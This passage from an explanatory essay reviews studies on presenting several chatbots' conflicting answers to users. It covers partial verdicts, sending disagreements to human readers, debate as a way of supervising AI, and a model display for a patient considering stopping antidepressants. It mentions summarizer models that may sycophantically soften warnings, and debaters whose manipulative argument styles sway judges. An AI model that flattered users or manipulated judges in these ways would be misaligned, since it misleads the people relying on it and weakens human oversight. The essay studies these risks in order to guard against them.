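| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial verdicts made people follow the advice more often when the verdicts agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but changed almost nothing when they disagreed.

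On the cars where the partial verdicts agreed, following the advice more often raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was usually right. If the advice is right a share p of the time, people gain 9.2p points by following right advice more often and lose 12.5(1 − p) points by rejecting wrong advice less often. The same change in behavior would therefore lower accuracy if p were below about 58%.

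Written explanations had a similar effect, raising accuracy by about three points without making people measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. Even people who saw both the partial verdicts and the explanations were right only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

The partial verdicts came from one model, while answers from different companies' models are at least somewhat independent. Agreement between those models is therefore better evidence than agreement in the experiment, and people who follow it more often are making less of a mistake. The indifference to conflict is more worrying for the patient, who saw two warnings and an approval and went ahead. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining why they differ and what the conflict means for the advice's reliability. The experiment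 didn't test these suggestions.

### Sending disagreements to a person

Organizations can use disagreement to decide which cases a person should examine. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models sort 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods stores must stock to accept food benefits. All four were at least 92% accurate on average at telling whether a comment supported the rule. But when they could name a comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave the same one for only 1.4% of comments. For 78%, they gave three or four different arguments between them.

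Giving the models 17 categories written by experts raised full agreement to 30% and cut the deepest disagreements to 12%, but the models still matched human labels on the main argument only 41% to 70% of the time. Najera and colleagues conclude that the categories suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. A panel of chatbots that could answer only "safe" or "unsafe" might hide differences in the same way.

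Najera and colleagues propose sending the contested comments to human readers. In a trial, one reader labeled 40 comments, then saw the models' labels, each with a quotation from the comment. The reader revised 21 labels, and nine of the revisions introduced an interpretation that no model had initially offered. One quotation helped the reader notice that a label had been too narrow. The trial shows that models' disagreements can prompt a person to think again, but the 40 comments included some on which the models agreed, and nobody measured whether the revised labels were better.

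There is better evidence that disagreement identifies difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared three companies' models with experts on 825 utterances and found that accuracy fell as the models disagreed more. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models also disagree more about ambiguous texts that divide people, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that a model has made a mistake. The models may disagree about the patient's plan because the message left out the dose. If so, the display should prompt for the dose before counting votes.

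Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) proposes an easier way to create disagreement, in which one prompt or workflow assigns roles such as skeptic and citation checker. Roles may add less variety than they appear to. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found that asking models to imitate particular experts hardly changed their answers, while switching to another company's model changed them much more. A model told to be a skeptic will still object, but it might object to a good plan too, so its reasons may be useful even though its objection shouldn't count as a vote against the plan.

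### A minority view with its reason

A display can show the majority's answer and flag any dissent beneath it, with the reason. This should keep a warning from a single model from being lost in a summary. Mishra and colleagues describe MEDLEY, a proposal for medical AI that keeps minority views for this purpose.

Experiments have tested part of this idea. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they also saw reasons why it might be wrong. But more text from a model doesn't always help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using a full document, selected passages from it, or a model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also quick with the model's explanation, but they trusted it too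 much and made more mistakes. A flag about withdrawal should therefore quote the drug's leaflet, so that the patient can check the claim without relying on another model.

Flagging the minority view would backfire for this patient, because that view is the approval the patient hoped for, and "One model disagrees" would draw attention to it. It makes more sense to flag views according to how much harm ignoring them would cause. The screen should flag a lone warning of a dangerous interaction even if nine models approve, and show a lone approval with its reason but without special emphasis.

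### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Carro and colleagues summarize the mixed results of 2024 experiments on debate between models. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the relevant text. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters didn't have this advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.

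Newer experiments have tested people who, like the patient, start with a belief about the answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true. In others, a single copy argued for one side, which was the right side about half the time. Participants could question the models in both kinds of session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

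The comparison favors debate, because few people would knowingly consult an adviser that is wrong half the time. From the session counts, people ended up right about 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it didn't. If an adviser is right a share a of the time, then

accuracy with one adviser = 84a + 37(1 − a)

This is higher than the 70.1% reached with debate when a is above about 70%. An ordinary chatbot might also express doubt, whereas this one had to argue its case. On questions that models usually get right, a debate could therefore make people less accurate by giving a false answer as much space as a true one. This problem, called *false balance*, applies to the patient if most models correctly answer that stopping suddenly is risky.

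Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

The best results came from combining several people's judgments. When each person judged alone after a debate and their votes counted in proportion to their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). The patient could have a partner and a friend read all the answers and write down separate opinions before talking about them.

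Carro and colleagues found that debate was less dependable when models did the judging. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative styles of argument moved human judges' verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

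### Steps that limit answer-shopping

Users can also take precautions of their own, whichever display they have.

Asking neutrally has the most direct evidence. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, one-sided searches changed what people believed, and imagining the opposite search beforehand halved the effect. The patient could ask each model to compare stopping at once, reducing the dose gradually and carrying on, and to give the main risks of each. If two answers conflict, the patient can show both to a model and ask it to compare them, without saying which one they prefer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) uses this format as an alternative to having the user argue for one answer.

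Partial evidence supports writing down one's own answer first. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which *cognitive forcing*, making people think before they can accept advice, reduced overreliance but took more effort. Tsuchiya and Baba had all their participants answer first, so their experiment can't show whether this helped. It could even harm the patient, whose written answer would be "stop on Saturday", because people tend to stick with their first answers. Writing down what would change the decision, such as "the leaflet says not to stop suddenly", would be more useful. The patient should also leave the answer out of the prompts to the models, because including it biases their answers toward it.

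Fixing the number of models and the selection rule beforehand is a proposal for chatbot users, although Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested a related method for researchers. The number matters as much as the rule. When each model independently approves 20% of bad plans, asking exactly five and following the majority lets through 5.8% of them, as before. Someone who keeps asking until approvals outnumber objections also appears to be following the majority. For a bad plan, let h be the chance that approvals ever get one ahead. Either the first model approves, or the person falls one behind and must gain two, which has a chance of h². So

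h = 0.2 + 0.8h²

The solution that applies is h = 0.25. The person carries out a quarter of their bad plans, which is worse than asking one model and following its advice.

Another proposal is to keep every answer visible. This makes a biased selection harder to forget and lets the patient give a partner an honest count, without anything as intrusive as the disclosure rules for auditors. But people in the car experiment could see the conflict and didn't use it, so visibility probably works better with a rule for what to do when the models disagree.

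### A display for the patient

Suppose the patient asked three models through one product and left out the dose. A poor summary might read, "The models agree that people can stop antidepressants after a stable period, but advise caution." Nothing in it is plainly false, and the patient could read it and stop on Saturday. A better display could read:

> The models disagree about whether you should stop on Saturday. Two of the three advise against stopping all at once, because it can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse, and suggest reducing the dose gradually with the doctor who prescribed it. The third calls stopping reasonable after eight good months and lists symptoms to watch for, but gives no reason to think that stopping at once is as safe as reducing gradually. None of them was given your dose, and models often make the same mistakes, so it's important to check what the leaflet says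 about stopping and to ask a pharmacist or your doctor before changing anything. You can read all three answers in full.

This proposed wording is based on the evidence above. It describes the conflict before any agreement between the models, and it gives the count without treating it as settling the question. Pointing out what the approval leaves out helps avoid false balance, because two neat paragraphs could otherwise look like equally good arguments. Mentioning the leaflet and the pharmacist gives the patient sources to check other than more AI answers.

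The model that writes the summary could itself be sycophantic. If it reads the patient's original message, it may soften the warnings to please someone who is looking forward to Saturday. Designers could instead give it the three answers and a neutral version of the question that keeps facts such as the dose and side effects. They could also test it on sets of answers that each contain one known dissent and count how often its summaries include the dissent.

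A display like this steers the patient, and some people will find it paternalistic. But it leaves the choice open and keeps an accurate count, which makes it easier to defend than hiding the approval or refusing to let the patient ask another model. Hiding the approval would be the same fault as hiding a warning, and it would do harm whenever the cautious models were wrong. The patient may also have good reason to accept the risk. If the patient asks a fourth model and it approves, the summary's first line can change to "two of four", with both warnings still underneath.
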